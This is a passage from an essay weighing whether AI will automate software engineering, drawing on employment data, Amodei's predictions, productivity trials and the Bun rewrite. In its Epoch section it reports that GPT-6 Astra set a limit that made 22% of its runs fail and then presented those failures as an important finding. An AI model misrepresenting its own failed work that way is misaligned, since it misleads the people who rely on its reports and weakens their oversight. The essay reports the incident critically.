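### Comparing the answers with employment data

Employment data suggest that young workers have more to worry about than the average survey respondent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though these jobs extend beyond software. The researchers did not find that AI was displacing workers on a wide scale.

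This is compatible with most developers seeing no threat to their current job, because an employer can cut entry-level jobs without dismissing anyone. Suppose a company has 100 developers, and every year ten leave and ten beginners replace them. If it hires only eight one year, entry-level hiring falls by a fifth. All 98 of its developers can still truthfully answer that AI has not threatened their jobs, and a question about current jobs does not cover the two people the company did not hire.

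More than half of Stack Overflow's 2025 respondents had been coding for over ten years, and only 14% for between one and five, so even a sharp rise in fear among beginners would barely change the overall result. If developers at the start of their careers made up 10% of the sample and the share of them who saw AI as a threat doubled from 15% to 30%, the overall figure would rise by only 1.5 points. People who have given up looking for work in software may not take the survey at all.

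Employers' accounts of their own hiring have a similar limitation. The Linux Foundation (2026), which sells technical training, reports that AI's net effect on technical hiring was +31% in 2026, up from +26% in 2025. Beginners could still be worse off if employers are adding experienced staff but hiring fewer graduates. The foundation also found that, in strategically important areas, organisations are far more likely to retrain existing staff than to hire, which would protect people who already have a job but do little for those looking for their first.

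## Developers' arguments that software engineering will not be automated soon

A developer can accept that AI writes most code and still doubt that it will soon do a software engineer's job. A developer with this view could reasonably answer in a survey that AI is no threat to their own job. It is easy to confuse writing most code with doing an engineer's job because the most quoted predictions by AI company leaders are about code.

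### What Dario Amodei predicted

The best-known prediction comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Speaking on 10 March 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, which meant by September 2025 at the latest. In twelve months, by March 2026, he said it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". He also said that programmers would still have to specify what a program is for, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design is secure. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually, but gave no date.

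Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. His prediction failed for the industry as a whole, since the developers JetBrains surveyed in 2026 had agents write just under half of their code on average. It came closer at Anthropic. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (Redwood Research, October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 90% of merged code (code accepted into a shared codebase) on a minority of Anthropic's teams and nearer 50% across the company. Shortly before, Amodei had told an interviewer that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to "many teams".

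By January 2026 the share was apparently much higher. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's Claude Code, had said on X that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Cherny was promoting his own product, but if he was right, Amodei's prediction of 90% came true at Anthropic a few months late, and his prediction of "essentially all" came true on time. John Gruber, who created the Markdown text format, had saved the prediction in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he conceded that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile".

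In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei called the share of code written by AI "a very weak criterion" and described several stronger ones. One was AI doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing features and writing memos. Another was AI doing all of today's tasks, which would still leave engineers with new work such as managing the AI. A third was companies needing 90% fewer engineers, which he also expected to happen eventually. He thought AI would be able to do "end-to-end coding" in one or two years, or between early 2027 and early 2028.

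Amodei's own figures for these measures are far apart. Within weeks of Cherny's "pretty much 100%", Amodei told Patel that coding models made work perhaps 15–20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. Patel compared the models to compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. Compilers write all of those instructions, and programmers still have jobs. Greenblatt adds that AI makes low-value code very easy to produce. If a developer writes 1,000 useful lines a week and has AI add 9,000 lines of charts and scripts that were barely worth having, AI has written 90% of the code, but the developer's useful output has hardly changed.

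### Writing code is the smaller part of the job

Conrad Irwin, a developer at the code editor company Zed, argued in "Why LLMs Can't Really Build Software" (August 2025) that good engineers work in a loop. They form a mental model of what the program should do, write code, form a second model of what the code actually does, and fix the differences. Irwin thought language models wrote code well but could not keep both mental models clear. When a test failed, for example, they could only guess whether the code or the test was wrong. Zed builds AI agents into its editor, so Irwin had no commercial reason to criticize language models.

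The argument that faster coding speeds up only part of a developer's work dates back to 1986. In "No Silver Bullet", Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, divided the difficulty of software into accidental difficulty, which comes from tools such as an awkward programming language, and essential difficulty, which lies in working out and testing a design that does what people need. Brooks pointed out that removing the accidental part could make developers ten times as productive only if it took up more than nine tenths of their effort. By the same reasoning, if writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the engineer becomes about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% of the work remains.

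In "Programming as Theory Building" (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly produce a theory, by which he meant their understanding of how the program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how to change it sensibly. He described a team that took over a compiler with its full code and documentation and could ask the original developers for advice. The new team still proposed extensions that would have ruined the design, while the original developers quickly saw simple ways to make the same changes within it. Naur concluded that code and documentation alone cannot pass on the theory.

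Amodei answered this argument in his interview with Patel by saying that a model can read an entire codebase at once and so learn in a moment what takes a new engineer months. He said that Claude Code users rarely complained that it didn't know their codebase. Patel replied that coding may be a special case, because the codebase itself contains much of what a worker needs to remember. Naur would probably have objected to both, since the reason for a design is often not in any file. The strength of Amodei's answer would then depend on how much a team writes down.

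Brooks's arithmetic also applies only to a tool that speeds up coding alone. If AI can draft the specification, choose a design and test it, the limit disappears. In September 2026 Latent Space, a newsletter for developers who build with AI, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and placed it in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". This was an impression from heavy use on practical tasks the writers chose themselves, but it concerns the whole job, which is what developers now disagree about.

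### Someone has to check the code and answer for it

Miguel Grinberg, who writes widely used Python tutorials, wrote in "Why Generative AI Coding Tools and Agents Do Not Work For Me" (June 2025) that the tools did not make him faster. He said he is responsible for the code he delivers and cannot pass liability for failures to the tool, so he has to review every line. Reviewing someone else's code takes him at least as long as writing his own. Many developers made a milder version of this point when they told Stack Overflow in 2026 that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it.

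There is good evidence that checking limits the gain. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of coding, tasks and meetings from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared changes in work at firms that adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that adopted it later or not at all. After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests (batches of code submitted for review). But the number of tasks and projects they completed rose by a small amount that could have been due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

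As the amount of code grew, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes. Chen and Stratton also found no clear effect on jobs, though their estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. Their data end in March 2026, and they count a firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers rarely use agents, so both the gains and the effect on jobs may be larger for the heaviest users.

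But AI can do much of the checking as well. Automated tests already catch many mistakes without anyone reading the code, and one model can review another's work. Accountability is harder to hand over, because a customer or a court will want a person or a company to answer for a failure. Still, one engineer could answer for the work of fifty agents, so the need for accountability protects the role but perhaps not many of the jobs.

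### The gains are smaller than they feel

Developers report large benefits from AI tools. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 69% of developers who used AI agents agreed that agents had increased their productivity. In JetBrains' survey the same year, nearly nine in ten developers who used AI said they saved at least an hour a week, and one in five said they saved eight hours or more.

Mike Judge, a software developer, tested whether AI made him faster and described the results in "Where's the Shovelware?" (September 2025). For six weeks he estimated how long each task would take, tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI, and timed the work. He was slower with AI by a median of 21%, though he had done too few tasks to rule out chance. He also argued that if AI made developers much more productive, there should have been a surge in new apps, games and websites, but he found no sign of one. Patel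 raised much the same point with Amodei a few months later.

Judge was following up a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

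The slowdown METR measured is now out of date, and even at the time it applied to developers working on code they already knew very well, which left AI less to contribute. The margin of error was also wide, from 2% to 39%. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) had found the opposite at Google, where 96 engineers given the same complex task finished about 21% faster with AI, again with a wide margin of error.

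The best answer to Judge is that the tools have improved a great deal since, but METR has had trouble measuring the improvement. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both margins of error include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, rightly objected to posts that presented the 18% figure as proven, since METR itself considers the data unreliable.

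The trial stopped measuring AI's effect reliably because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. One left out tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. If AI saves 90% of the time on two of a developer's ten tasks and nothing on the other eight, a trial that includes only those eight will find that AI has no effect. METR therefore thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than it measured. Lower pay, $50 an hour compared with $150 in the first trial, may also have put some developers off.

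METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, a quarter of them software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The difference may arise because people use AI for quick jobs that weren't important enough to do before. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave figures of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both were exaggerating.

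METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same task, speeding up a program that trains an AI model, which avoided the problem of people choosing their own tasks. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much AI helps in total. But Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's latest model as recently as February 2026, and a gain of this size over it makes any estimate based on early 2025 tools look badly out of date.

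### How the arguments look in late 2026

A striking case against the sceptics is the rewrite of Bun, a popular set of tools for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) described moving 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He worked alone, supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices, and he estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

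Sumner estimated that his work on Bun would have taken three engineers a year, or roughly 700 working days. Even if he overestimated tenfold, he finished about six times as fast with AI. This is very hard to reconcile with the view that the gains are mostly imagined. Sumner has a stake in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an Anthropic model before its release. But Bun's code is public, and Claude Code has run on the new version since June.

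The rewrite also weakens the argument that people must check AI-written code. At least two other Claudes reviewed the code each Claude wrote. They saw only the changes, and Sumner had told them to look for reasons the code was wrong. He read much of the code himself, but when he found a recurring mistake he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Bun already had a test suite that made over a million checks, and the new version passed all of it before he merged the code. Nineteen known bugs still got through, and the team has since fixed them all. Most software lacks such an extensive test suite, and without it Sumner would have had little basis for accepting a million lines he had not fully read.

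The case is less relevant to whether AI can decide what to build, because the old program served as an exact specification. Sumner, who had written the first version, supplied the understanding that Naur considered essential. He chose the new language, decided to translate everything at once, and spent three hours working out with Claude how to convert the code. The developer Simon Willison (2026) called the work "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which credits Sumner as much as Claude.

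*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on less clearly specified work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The models were given tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it in one try.

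A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Epoch mostly does research, so the results apply to software engineering only by analogy, but they support the view that judgement is harder to automate than coding. GPT-6 Astra misread its own failed runs, which also counts against relying on AI to do all the checking.

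METR's findings about AI research also support the argument that software engineering will not be automated soon. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

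Of the three arguments, the claim that the gains from AI tools are illusory has become the least convincing. Checking AI output still slows many teams down, though much less where good tests exist. The argument that an engineer's work is mostly deciding and understanding remains the most convincing, but it rests on what models cannot yet do well, and Epoch expects models to meet its standard on more tasks as they improve.

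### How well developers can forecast automation

Some prominent developers have changed their minds quickly. Sumner did not expect the Bun rewrite to work when he started, but decided to go through with it a few days later, when most of the tests were passing. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote almost all of his project nanochat by hand in October 2025 because he found agents "net unhelpful" for it. In January 2026 he reported that agents were writing about 80% of his code, which he attributed to a jump in the models' abilities. Bowley was still sceptical in April 2026. He accepted that developers had come to depend on AI, but did not accept that METR had shown how much faster it made them.

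Developers know better than anyone what their work involves, and they can often tell exactly where a tool fails, but they are less reliable on how much it helps. Participants in METR's first trial overestimated the benefit of AI by 39 percentage points on tasks they had just finished, so enthusiasts have as much reason as sceptics to doubt their own impressions. Both sides also have something to gain. Developers would like to believe that their skills will stay valuable, and Sumner, Cherny and Amodei work for a company that sells the tools.

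Their experience of AI may also be out of date. Irwin, Grinberg and Judge all wrote about the tools of 2025. The people in METR's 2026 survey had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months. A forecast also depends on how fast the models will improve, which developers learn little about from building software. Greenblatt, who follows that question closely, rejected Amodei's 90% claim in October 2025 but still gave about even odds that AI would fully automate research engineering at the leading AI company by the start of 2032.
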